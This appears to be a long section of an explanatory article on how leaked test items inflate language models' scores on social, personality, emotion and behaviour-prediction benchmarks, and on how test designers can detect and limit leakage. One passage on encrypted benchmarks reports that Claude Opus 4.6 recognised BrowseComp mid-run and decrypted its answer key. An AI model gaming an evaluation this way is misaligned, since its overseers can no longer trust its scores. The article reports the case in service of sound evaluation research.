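Much of the newer models' lead on MMLU came from the question format. ARC and HellaSwag usually score the probability a model gives each answer's text, and the newer models had no significant lead in that format. When the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one, as MMLU does, the newer models had a large lead. Switching MMLU to the first format removed their lead there. Leaked MMLU answers are therefore unlikely to be the main cause, since they should have helped in both formats.

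The result for GSM8K is less clear, because training on hundreds of thousands of mathematics problems teaches a model mathematics as well as the test format. If a newer model had already learned from such problems, part of its 19-point lead was real skill, even though an older model could catch up with the same training.

The distinction matters a good deal for SocialIQa because common instruction collections include its training split. If the models' weights are public, a researcher can correct for this by training each model on that split's 33,410 questions, in the same format, before testing them. Suppose model A scores 84% and model B 78% before this training, and 86% and 85% after it. A's lead shrinks from 6 points to 1, so up to 5 points of the original lead may have come from better preparation.

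Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) did this in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* with 61 models of up to 14 billion parameters and 24 benchmarks, including SocialIQa. They measured the agreement between two rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, τ rose from 0.52 before practice to 0.76 after it. If there are no ties, this means that two benchmarks put an average of 76% of model pairs in the same order before practice and 88% after it.

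They also ranked the models by how well each predicted Wikipedia text written in 2025, after the models' release. Once every model had practised, the agreement between this ranking and their SocialIQa ranking rose from 0.52 to 0.79. Unequal practice therefore probably explains some of the differences between models on SocialIQa. But the result also suggests that SocialIQa ranks equally practised models largely by general language ability, which is a problem if it is meant to measure something specifically social.

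Another limit is that the method compares what models can achieve after training, whereas a user may care about how they perform now. It also does not remove the advantage of a model that has memorised the test questions, and researchers cannot run the necessary training on many commercial models. Most classic social tests have no training split, and generating hundreds of practice stories for a false-belief test such as Sally-Anne would mainly teach models the standard plot.

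*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) offers a version of the method that uses reinforcement learning and needs no separate practice set. It brought the rankings on GSM8K and another mathematics benchmark closer together, but nobody appears to have tried it on a false-belief test. *Leaderboard Incentives* uses game theory to support the method, proving that, under mild conditions, equal training before the test leads to a single stable outcome in which the best underlying model ranks first. Under current practice, competition for rank has no stable outcome because some developer can always gain by changing strategy.

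### A worked range for a social score

Suppose an open base model with 7 billion parameters scores 86% on a hypothetical multiple-choice social test with 2,000 questions. A search of its training data finds 30% of the questions with their answers, each appearing about four times. Leakage inflates the score by the share of leaked questions multiplied by the average gain on a leaked question, L − L₀, where L is the model's accuracy on the leaked questions and L₀ is what that accuracy would have been without the leak.

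The OLMo-7B experiment used a model of this size and the same number of copies. Scores rose by an average of 17 points immediately after the leak, and about 2 points of the gain remained on HellaSwag and PIQA after further training. The share of leaked items is also uncertain, because the search may have missed reworded copies. In the second row, we therefore assume that the true share is 60% and that reworded copies help as much as exact ones.

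| Share of items leaked | Leak mostly forgotten (2 points per leaked item) | Leak still fresh (17 points per leaked item) |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.6 points of inflation, 85.4% without the leak | 5.1 points of inflation, 80.9% without the leak |
| 60% | 1.2 points of inflation, 84.8% without the leak | 10.2 points of inflation, 75.8% without the leak |

Doubling the share of leaked items doubles the inflation, but a fresh leak inflates the score 8.5 times as much as a mostly forgotten one. Finding out when the model saw the questions is therefore more useful than searching for a few more copies. If the questions were in an instruction collection that the developer added near the end of training, the right-hand column gives the better estimate. Even that column probably overstates the inflation, since a model that would score 81% without leakage can gain at most 19 points on a typical item.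 Marking every leaked item wrong, as the Anti-Hack score does, would remove between 26 and 29 points if 30% of the items had leaked.

The effect of practice on the test's training questions has to be estimated separately. Suppose similar models that have not seen those questions gain 6 points from training on them, while this model gains only 2. Its head start from practice is then about 4 points, and its score without practice or leaked test items would be between 71.8% and 81.4%. The lower figure may subtract some points twice, because a model that has memorised test answers also has less to gain from practice. Someone choosing a model to use without further training should subtract only the inflation from leaked items, since what the model learned from practice may still help it with new questions.

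## Checking questionnaires, emotion tests and predictions of human behaviour

Personality questionnaires, emotional-intelligence tests and predictions of experimental results each need their own check for leakage. Questionnaires have no right answers, so exposure can distort a model's profile but can't inflate its score. Emotional-intelligence tests have an answer key, but it comes from experts or from a psychological theory. When a model predicts the outcome of an experiment, the published result may have leaked into its training data.

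### Questionnaires without right answers

In a personality questionnaire, or inventory, people rate how well a list of statements describes them. The Big Five Inventory covers openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Some of its statements are reverse-coded, which means that agreeing with them lowers the score for the trait. On a scale from 1 to K:

score on a reverse-coded item = K + 1 − rating

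Reverse-coded items are scored backwards, so somebody who rates "is reserved" 5 out of 5 gets 1 for extraversion on that item. These items help catch people who agree with everything. If half the items are reversed, a person who rates every statement 5 gets an average of 3. But a respondent who knows the scoring key can rate the outgoing statements 5 and the reserved ones 1, and get an average of 5.

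A model could use such knowledge without being told to. It might recognise the inventory and give the answers that look best, or repeat a typical profile from the psychology papers in its training data. Its answers would then be a poor guide to how it behaves in conversation.

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, tested 21 models' knowledge of four inventories: the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44), the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. In one task, the model received only the inventory's name and an item's number and had to write out the item. The researchers measured the similarity between embeddings of the reply and the real item, where 1 is a perfect match. For comparison, they measured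 how similar the real items are to a plain definition of the trait. In another task, they hid the most important word of each item and asked the model to restore it.

| Inventory | Similarity of the recalled item | Similarity of a plain definition | Hidden words restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34% |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57% |
| MFQ | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35% |
| SD-3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31% |

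On average, then, the models' attempts to recall an item were about as close to it as a textbook definition of the trait is. This only weakly supports the paper's conclusion that BFI-44 and PVQ-40 are strongly contaminated. The task may also miss some exposure, since a model that has memorised every item but matches them to the wrong numbers would score badly.

The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-5, since superseded, reached a similarity of 0.67 on BFI-44 and restored 84% of the hidden words. Many adjectives would fit a sentence such as "I see myself as someone who is ...", so a model could hardly restore that many without having seen the inventory, probably many times.

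Han and colleagues also tested whether the models knew how the questionnaires are scored. The models matched items to traits almost perfectly, with an average F1 (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) of 0.94. When asked how many points each response earns, they were off by 0.44 points on average, compared with 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale. When asked to choose the response that would produce a given score, they missed it by 0.45 points, compared with 1.73 for guessing.

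These three results are poor evidence of leakage. The prompts included the item and either its trait or a list of traits to choose from, and anyone who understands the word "reserved" can work out that it belongs to extraversion and should lower the extraversion score. A capable reader who had never seen the inventory would easily beat random guessing, so a better comparison would be performance on the same tasks with newly written items.

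A low score can also mislead. Llama 3.1 405B was off by 2.25 points per response on BFI-44, which is worse than guessing. A model that scored every item backwards would be off by 2.4, so Llama probably had the direction of the scale wrong, and its low score is weak evidence of whether it had seen the inventory.

The results show that many models can produce almost any profile on request. Han and colleagues leave to later work whether models use this ability when simply asked to describe themselves. A direct check would give the same model both the published inventory and new items for the same traits, then compare the two profiles.

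The closest existing evidence compares models' questionnaire ratings with their behaviour. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave nine models the Big Five Inventory and also asked them to respond to five short scenarios in their own words. Two of the nine, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, then rated all the answers for personality. Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on the inventory and 5 out of 5 in the scenarios. Exposure to the inventory could explain the gap, but so could the small number of scenarios or a tendency of chat models to sound enthusiastic. A role-playing prompt also raised Mixtral's neuroticism from 2 to 5, so there may be no stable profile for a leak to distort.

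*A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists two other known weaknesses: models handle reverse-coded items inconsistently and lean towards socially desirable answers. The inconsistency suggests that models don't always apply the scoring key even when they have learned it. A model can give socially desirable answers without having seen the questionnaire in training, because it is usually obvious which answer makes a person look good.

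### Emotional-intelligence tests

The emotional-intelligence tests in recent studies describe a situation and offer several answers. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the question is what Alfonso most likely feels. The correct answer is relief.

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3, all now superseded. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the original validation studies. In a second experiment, ChatGPT-4 wrote new items for each test, and 467 people answered both the original items and the new ones. (For the first two tests in the table, they answered a short version.)

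| Test | What it asks | People in the original studies | Models | Full item list online | Change for people on the new items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | What should the person in the story do? | 52% | 78% | Yes | +24 points |
| STEU | What does the person feel? | 60% | 78% | Yes | −1 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Which two emotions does the person feel? | 67% | 85% | Yes | −21 |
| GECo Regulation | Which two thoughts would you have in this situation at work? | 56% | 86% | No, under copyright | +11 |
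| GECo Management | How would you respond to an upset colleague or client? | 45% | 75% | No link given | −5 |

The models' lead is 18 to 26 points on the three tests with full item lists online and 30 points on each of the other two. If published items were the main reason for the lead, it should be largest on the first three. The smaller lead on those tests is only mild evidence against leakage, because the tests differ in other ways and copyrighted items can still end up on the web.

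The pattern of errors also suggests that the models weren't simply reciting memorised answers. Across 105 items, the models tended to do better on those that more people got right (r = 0.46), whereas a model reciting a complete answer key would do equally well on every item. A partial leak could still produce this pattern, so the correlation doesn't rule out some inflation of the scores.

The models may also have learned the theories behind the answer keys. The STEU key follows appraisal theory, which links each emotion to a way of judging a situation, and the GECo Management key follows a theory of how people handle conflict. A model trained on psychology textbooks has probably read about both. As with ATOMIC and SocialIQa, the source of a test can leak even if none of its items do. Such leakage may not matter to someone who wants a model that knows the psychology of emotion, but it would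 make comparing the model's score with those of people who never studied these theories a little unfair.

To estimate score inflation, a researcher needs to know how the difficulty of the new items changed for people and how accurately models answer the same items. Schlegel and colleagues, who created the items to find out whether ChatGPT-4 could write a usable test, do not report the models' accuracy. On average, people found the old and new versions about equally hard, at 62% and 63%, but their scores on individual tests rose or fell by much more. On GEMOK-Blends, people lost 21 points, so a model could fall from 85% to 64% without any excess drop. On STEM, people gained 24 points, which a model could not match because it would need to score 102%.

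Running other models on these items would take little effort, but the results would be hard to interpret. ChatGPT-4 also wrote the answer key, and people agree with that key on only 47% of the new GEMOK-Blends items, so some of its answers may be wrong. Models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. The new items have also been online with the paper since May 2025, so current models may have trained on them.

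The procedure may itself have leaked some of the test's answers. Before asking ChatGPT-4 for new items, the researchers told it the correct answers to the original items it had missed. If their account settings allowed OpenAI to train on the chat, later models could have learned those answers.

### A judgement test with an unpublished key

*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) used a test whose answer key is not public. The test describes 12 situations in a team, such as a heated disagreement about how to do a shared task, and offers four responses to each. The test-taker picks the best and the worst. The key is based on ratings by 109 team-development consultants, and the test's makers release it only on request. The situations and responses are published.

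Each correct choice earns a point, and picking the best response as the worst, or the worst as the best, loses one, so scores range from −24 to 24. Five chatbots took the test ten times each. The researchers compared them with 276 applicants for pilot training, who tend to do better on such tests than the general population.

| Test-taker | Average score |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.4 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 17.5 |
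| You.com | 16.8 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 14.5 |
| Pilot applicants | 14.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 13.9 |

The top three did significantly better than the applicants, and the other two did about as well. Newer models have replaced all of them.

Keeping the key private protects against a model learning it from the web during training or looking it up during the test. Looking it up is a concern here because Copilot, Gemini and You.com could search the web. The protection is incomplete, because somebody who received the key could have posted it, and an article could discuss the best response to a particular situation.

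In situation 9, 59% of the applicants chose the response that the experts considered best, but none of the chatbots chose it in any of their 50 attempts. A model that had memorised the answer key would have chosen that response. This result, together with the fact that the key is private, makes recitation an unlikely explanation for the high scores.

The test also has only twelve situations, and repeating them ten times doesn't make the sample larger. In earlier studies, its internal consistency among people was only 0.44 to 0.67, where 1 is perfect, so it measures a person's skill rather imprecisely. Mittelstädt and colleagues point out that a high score means agreement with Western experts, and that choosing a good response on paper doesn't show that a chatbot would behave well in a conversation.

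### Predicting experiments that have already happened

Some researchers test social understanding by describing an experiment to a model and asking how people behaved in it. If the paper was in the training data, the model may repeat the published result instead of predicting it. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, report 78% accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics literature. Such literature is very likely to be in a model's training data, so the figure is hard to interpret alone. Experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas were harder to predict, which is weak evidence that the models were not just repeating memorised results, since memorisation should help with any topic.

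The main way to control for leakage is to use experiments whose results were not public at the model's training cutoff. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, uses 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 476 treatment effects and 105,165 participants. A treatment effect is the change in people's average answer caused by an intervention, such as reading a persuasive message. GPT-4 simulated how a representative sample would respond, and the researchers calculated the predicted effects from the simulated responses.

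GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the actual effects, as good as or better than human forecasters' predictions. Its predictions remained accurate for unpublished experiments that could not have been in its training data, so recall of published results can't fully explain its accuracy.

Another way to judge such a result is to compare it with human forecasts. Lippert, Dreber and colleagues (2024), in *Can large language models help predict results*, asked GPT-4 and 119 experts to forecast a large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the actual effects, and the experts' had a correlation of 0.87. If experts can predict the results that well, a model doesn't need to have read them to do the same, though this doesn't rule out leakage.

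An unpublished experiment may also resemble many published ones. If a hundred earlier studies found that a certain kind of message slightly changes people's opinions, a model can predict the next result without considering how anyone would react. Such a prediction is useful to a policymaker, but as a test of social understanding it has much the same problem as a new Sally–Anne false-belief story with different names, which a model can answer because the script is familiar.

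### Results released after the cutoff

The most careful recent use of the cutoff control is in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Vivalt, 2026). Vivalt gave models the public plans of experiments and asked them to predict the effects without web access. Her main sample has 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first appeared in 2026. She tested each model only on papers released after that model's cutoff.

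A paper's release date alone cannot rule out leakage, because researchers often present results at conferences or mention them on their websites first. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures and excluded the affected papers. She also asked the models to report any results they remembered. They reported none from the papers she kept but some from papers she had excluded, so the question can reveal leaks. A model's failure to report a result is weaker evidence that no leak occurred, since the model may use what it learned without identifying the source.

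The next table covers 862 questions from the 21 papers released in May 2026 or later. The error is the average squared difference between the predicted and reported effects, with effects measured in standard deviations.

| Forecast | Training cutoff | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.0299 |
| Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.0226 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.0233 |
| Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.0226 |
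| Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.0213 |
| Average effect in the other papers | | 0.0348 |
| Always zero | | 0.0400 |

GPT-6 Astra's error was 39% lower than that of a forecaster who always predicts the average effect in the other papers. Opus 4.6's training data ended at least eight months before the first of these papers came out, yet it did as well as Opus 4.8, whose data ended five months later. If the accuracy came from leakage through early disclosures, Opus 4.8 should have done better. GPT-5.1 did worse than the others, but it is also a less capable model, so its older data may not be the reason.

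Squared error allows a further check that a correlation doesn't. A reported effect is the true effect plus random error, because each experiment has a limited number of participants. For a forecaster that has not seen the result:

expected squared error = (forecast − true effect)² + SE²

where SE is the standard error of the reported effect. Vivalt subtracts SE² to estimate how far the forecasts are from the true effects. A model that copied the published number would have a squared error of zero, so the subtraction would give a negative result. For the 538 questions with a known standard error, GPT-6 Astra's error was 0.0236 before the subtraction and 0.0145 after it. The positive remainder shows that the model was not reciting results wholesale, though a few leaked papers could be hidden in the average.

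Vivalt tested for leakage by removing the papers that each model had predicted best, up to about half of the sample. The models still beat the average-effect forecast on the rest. This test is demanding because it also removes papers that a model predicted well without leakage.

The models drafted 14,103 questions from the plans, but only about a tenth could be matched closely enough to a reported result to enter the main sample. The plans were unusually detailed, which probably made the results easier to predict. Vivalt also left out experiments published before the cutoff, so her study can't show how much leakage inflates accuracy scores for those experiments, such as the 78% on the economics experiments.

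When all the results are already public, researchers can compare model versions instead. *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (2026) tests whether models can predict how much support for climate action people think there is in their country. It compares models trained before the survey results came out with later versions from the same developers. If the older version does equally well, leakage is unlikely to explain the newer one's accuracy. If the newer version does better, the comparison can't show whether leakage is the cause, because newer versions are usually more capable.

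Claims about "unseen" experiments need particular care. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 open experiments. On studies left out of this training, their best model's predictions matched the distribution of human responses 36% more closely. But those studies may still have been in the pretraining corpus, and open data is more likely than most to be there.

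Critics have also questioned what successful prediction means. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026) concludes that simulated participants sometimes approximate human behaviour but are unreliable as replacements for people. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, warned in a 2026 commentary on the published version of the study by Hewitt and colleagues that predicting people's responses is not the same as understanding people. For example, in Vivalt's figures, a forecaster who knows nothing about the experiments and predicts an effect of zero every time has a mean squared error of only 0.04, because most of the effects are small.

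## Designing and reporting a social test that leaks less

Designers of a new social test can prevent some leakage from the start, mainly through how they produce and publish the items, what they ask about them, and when they stop using them.

### Publishing the items

The easiest protection is a canary string, a unique random code that the author puts in every file of a test. Developers can remove any document with that code from their training data. If a model can reproduce the code, it probably trained on text that contained it. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) explains that each BIG-bench task contains one. *BetterBench* (2024), which sets out quality criteria for benchmarks, recommends adding one to the main code and to all public prompt and data files.

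Canary strings work only if developers filter for them. According to the blog post *Reasons to care about Canary Strings*, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, and the much later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 all reproduced BIG-bench's string. Google removes text that contains benchmark questions instead of filtering for the string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini argues that this method is stronger because it also catches questions copied without the string. But Google can look only for questions it knows about, so a little-known psychology test would still benefit from a string.

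A model that reproduces BIG-bench's canary string gives only weak evidence that it trained on any particular test, because many later benchmarks include the same string. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, concludes from a reproduced string that Google probably trained on a broad set of benchmark data, but blog posts about evaluation also contain the string. An author can put two strings in a test: BIG-bench's, which existing filters may recognise, and a new one that identifies only that test.

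Encryption depends less on developers' cooperation. Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *Stop Uploading Test Data in Plain Text*, recommend putting the items in a password-protected archive and publishing the password next to it. A crawler then stores only scrambled text, while a researcher can open the file in seconds. Ordinary compression isn't enough, because some crawlers unpack files automatically. They also recommend a licence that forbids sharing adapted copies, to keep people from reposting the decrypted text. But for social tests, such a licence could also keep researchers from publishing altered or translated items. Printing the stories in a paper undoes the protection, so authors should illustrate a test only with items they no longer use for scoring.

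A published password also doesn't stop an agent that can run code. OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026) describes how the model recognised BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, while taking it and decrypted the answers. Anthropic flagged 11 unintended solutions in a run with several agents. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those problems, the system still solved eight of them, and its score fell only slightly, from 86.81% to 86.57%. Keeping the password secret would help, but *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that this protection lasts only as long as the password stays secret.

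Some benchmark developers publish the questions but keep the answers on a server that grades submissions. Others can still work out the answers and post them, and researchers may not bother to submit. For five benchmarks with such a server, Jacovi and colleagues found an average of 4.2 models per benchmark whose developers had used the public development questions instead of submitting to the server. Withholding the answers to a false-belief test achieves almost nothing, because most adults can work them out. Withholding makes more sense for the test of team situations whose answers come from consultants' ratings.

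Keeping the whole test private protects it from crawlers, but a company still receives the items when somebody tests its model online. Jacovi and colleagues therefore advise against testing any commercial model whose maker doesn't promise to exclude the prompts from training. Outsiders also can't check a private test for ambiguity, which was a serious problem with the altered false-belief stories. OpenAI now favours privately written tests with trained human graders, but acknowledges that they take a lot of resources.

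### Why private tests saturate too

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close together, near the highest score anyone has reached, that it can no longer tell them apart. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation for 60 benchmarks from the scores of the top five models:

saturation index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

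The index is 1 if the five models tie and approaches 0 as the gap between them grows beyond what chance would produce. It was at least 0.7 for 29 of the 60 benchmarks. Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that hiding the test data is not enough to prevent saturation.

Only four of the benchmarks were private, so the comparison could easily have missed a large difference. The index also doesn't measure leakage. A private test will saturate without any leak if all the leading models learn to do the task. A public test can look less saturated after a leak if one developer trained on it and that developer's model pulled ahead of the others. The result is a good reason not to expect a private test to keep separating the best models for years, but it doesn't show that private items leak or that publishing items is harmless.

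The count of 29 also depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error using the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose the best model gets 90% and the fifth-best 86% on 2,000 questions. The formula treats the 2,000 questions as about 45, which gives a standard error of 6.9 points and an index of 0.71, or high saturation. With all 2,000 questions, the standard error is 1.0 point and the index is almost zero. Changing this setting leaves the ranking of the benchmarks much the same, but only 18.3% of them stay in the same saturation category.

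A test's age and number of questions were most consistently linked to saturation. Larger tests were less saturated, though this is partly a result of how saturation is calculated.

### Generating stories with known answers

Encryption can't protect an item adapted from a web page, because the page stays online. Authors can avoid this problem by having a program generate new stories. The difficulty is to know the right answer to each one without paying someone to work it out. ExploreToM, which Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, describe, does this by keeping a record of what every character believes:

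1. A language model proposes characters, rooms, objects, containers and topics of conversation, all at once so that they fit together.
2. The program builds a plot from actions such as entering a room, moving an object or telling somebody a fact. Each action has conditions. Charles can enter the kitchen only if he isn't already in it.
3. After every action, the program updates the facts and each character's beliefs. If Beth salts an apple while Anne is in the room and Charles is out, it records that Anne knows about the salt and Charles doesn't. It can also add a secret witness, or a character too distracted to notice.
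4. The program writes questions, such as whether Charles knows that the apple is salted, and takes the answers from its record.
5. It searches for plots on which a chosen model does badly.
6. A language model can then rewrite the plot as more natural prose, one action at a time, while a model acting as judge checks that the recorded beliefs still hold.

The search extends the partial plot with the lowest value of:

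f = (the model's accuracy on questions about the plot so far) + 0.1 × (the share of random continuations that break the author's requirements)

The search favours plots that are hard for the model and can still become the kind of story the author wants, such as one with three characters and two rooms.

A person checked 100 questions and agreed with 99% of the program's answers. Agreement fell to 89% on the rewritten stories, so Sclar and colleagues use the plain plots for testing and the rewritten stories only for training.

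GPT-4o, long superseded, scored 9% on the hardest set of stories, which the search had selected because GPT-4o failed them. The score therefore doesn't estimate how often it would fail on ordinary stories about belief. Many of its errors also had little to do with characters holding different beliefs. GPT-4o got 58% of the questions right when the answer depended on which character the question was about, but only 37% when the answer was the same for every character.

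StorySim, the program by Getachew and Saparov that adds random events around a few fixed ones, has no search and doesn't need a language model. In one design, eight characters move among six connected rooms for 100 steps:

- At step 10, Bob and Alice meet in a room.
- At step 11, Alice moves to a second room, and Bob knows where she went.
- For the next 30 steps, the program adds random events that don't affect either of them.
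- Alice then moves to a third room without Bob's knowledge.
- Random events that don't affect them fill the remaining steps.

Bob should think that Alice is in the second room. The author can lengthen or shorten the 30-step gap without changing this answer, and a wrong answer suggests which shortcut the model used. A common mistake was to name the room where the two first met.

### When the generator becomes familiar

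Getachew and Saparov searched C4 for five-word sequences from their stories and found none, but a generator's plots can become familiar to a model even when the wording is new. They also changed the setting from rooms to holes in a field and to conference calls, and GPT-4 did about equally well at most gap lengths. This is mild evidence that its performance didn't depend on the setting, but it could still have depended on the plot, which stayed the same.

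An experiment by Sclar and colleagues suggests how much familiarity could affect scores. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on 79,700 ExploreToM examples, and its score on ToMi rose from 68% to 95%, although the examples came from a different generator. Its score on Hi-ToM, a harder successor to ToMi, rose from 30% to 59%. It gained 6 points on BigToM, which has more varied stories, but did not improve on the conversations in FANToM.

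The researchers see this as an improvement in reasoning about beliefs, and part of it may be. But the gains were largest on the tests most like the training stories, which would also happen if the model had learned the format. FANToM's conversations are much longer than the training examples, so the lack of a gain there doesn't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer could train on a generator's public output and raise its model's score on any later stories from that generator.

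An author can check whether a model has learned the generator's patterns by keeping one family of plots unpublished. If the model does well on the published kinds of plot but much worse on a private kind that people find equally easy, it has probably learned those patterns.

### Asking for more than a belief

Another way to make the usual answer less useful is to ask what follows from a belief. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) does this with two-sentence stories. Language models drafted 3,600 of them, and the researchers kept the 1,147 that all three human annotators approved. In one story, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model being tested must say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and, after learning that she paid, whether that was reasonable.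 Guessing would give 50% on each question.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Newer models have replaced all the models tested. When the prompt included the model's own answer about awareness, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores rose to 96.9% on behaviour and 84.1% on judgement, so it could use that answer but often didn't without the reminder. GPT-4o still scored only 42.2% on judgement. Scores far below 50% suggest that the models judged Mary by what the reader knows, perhaps because they failed to take her point of view or understood "reasonable" differently. Gu and colleagues report that people answer the three questions more consistently.

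SimpleToM is vulnerable to leakage because the main character is unaware in every story. The correct answer to the awareness question is therefore always "no", and an action like paying for the chips is always reasonable. A model could learn this pattern from the public dataset without memorising any of the stories. Llama 3.2 1B scored 91.8% on awareness, higher than the 3B and 8B Llama models, but only 22.1% on behaviour. A habit of answering "no" would explain these results. Adding matched stories in which the character is aware, for example because Mary has looked inside the can, would provide the missing true-belief control.

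In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) test whether agents can act on what others know. Two or more agents share a simulated house, but each has private information, has access to only some rooms and can send only a limited number of messages. For example, one agent may know which cabinet an object belongs in, while only another can reach it. The simulator checks whether the objects end up where they should, and each agent also answers questions about what the others know.

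To renew the test, a coding agent writes new tasks. Its examples are mostly tasks that current models failed. A trial run removes tasks that are still impossible when every agent knows all the secrets. This keeps the tasks new, but the rules stay the same, so models could still become familiar with the kind of task.

On the hard set, none of the seven models completed any task in all three attempts, yet they answered an average of 45% of the belief questions correctly. This contrast overstates the gap, because a task had to be completed three times to count, while a question needed only one correct answer. In single attempts, the models completed about 5% of the tasks. On the standard set, they averaged about 19% on both measures, so the gap depends heavily on the choice of tasks. The hard tasks were developed from examples that models had failed to complete, which would lower task completion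 more than question accuracy.

In *SOTOPIA*, a 2024 benchmark by Xuhui Zhou and colleagues, two agents converse as characters with private goals, such as a buyer and a seller. A judge rates how well each reached its goal, kept its secrets and treated the other. Memorised answers are of little use because the other agent's replies vary. But the score also depends on the other agent, and the judge is often a language model with its own biases.

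| Test | Main cost | Noise | Role of model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreToM | The search tries up to 50 partial plots per story, with a model call for every question | People disagree with about 1% of the answers, or 11% after rewriting | They check the settings and the rewritten prose |
| StorySim | Little beyond running the models | A standard error of up to 5 points with 100 stories | None |
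| SimpleToM | Human checks of 3,600 drafts | A 95% margin of up to 3 points | None |
| EnactToM | A 3D simulator and several agents per attempt | A standard error of up to 4.6 points; the reported percentages fit about 40 tasks per set | Two models screen new tasks, and the simulator scores them |
| SOTOPIA | A live conversation for every score | The partner and the judge both affect the result | A model usually gives the score |

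### When to drop a leaked test

OpenAI's decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified is a useful precedent because leakage was only one of its reasons. The company audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because its o3 model didn't solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. With that many flawed problems, a model without leaked information was unlikely to score above 84%, and the best published score had already reached 80.9%. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and it may have solved some of them by recalling the original fixes. Further gains would therefore have been weak evidence of programming ability.

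A replacement test can quickly lose its usefulness too. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and a later OpenAI audit found that the leading models' scores on its public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Much of that gain may be real progress, but authors should decide in advance when to revise or retire a test, as Akhtar and colleagues recommend.

Researchers should stop using a leaked social test when the likely inflation is as large as the score differences they want to interpret, and neither scoring only the unleaked items nor writing new ones can correct for it. This now applies to the Maxi and Sally–Anne stories, unless researchers pair them with true-belief controls.

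SocialIQa can't reliably rank two models that score 84% and 86%, because overlapping text can inflate scores by up to three points and practice may add more. But a model that scores 60% is still very probably worse at the task than either.

### What to report

Outsiders can rarely assess leakage when information about it is missing. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (2024) examined 30 language models and found that only nine had enough published data for others to judge their overlap with tests. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models and build narrow benchmarks for their own task. Following this advice makes more of the checks below possible.

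| What to report | Details a reader needs |
|---|---|
| Model version and cutoff | The exact version, whether it is a base, instruct or reasoning model, the newest text in any training stage, and whether it could search the web during the test |
| Test release date | When the items first went online, the age of any story they are based on, and whether anyone had already entered them into a commercial chatbot |
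| Overlap method and threshold | Which training text the search covered, the length of the matching runs, the measure, the threshold, and whether it could find reworded copies |
| Clean-subset score | The score, the number of clean items and the standard error |
| New-item score | The score, the number of new items, who or what wrote them, and when |
| True-belief controls | Separate scores for false-belief and true-belief items, as well as the average |
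| Human baseline | How many people answered the same old, new and altered items, with the same wording, and how they scored |
| Checks that weren't possible | The reason for each gap, such as private training data, no access to word probabilities or too few items for a clean subset |
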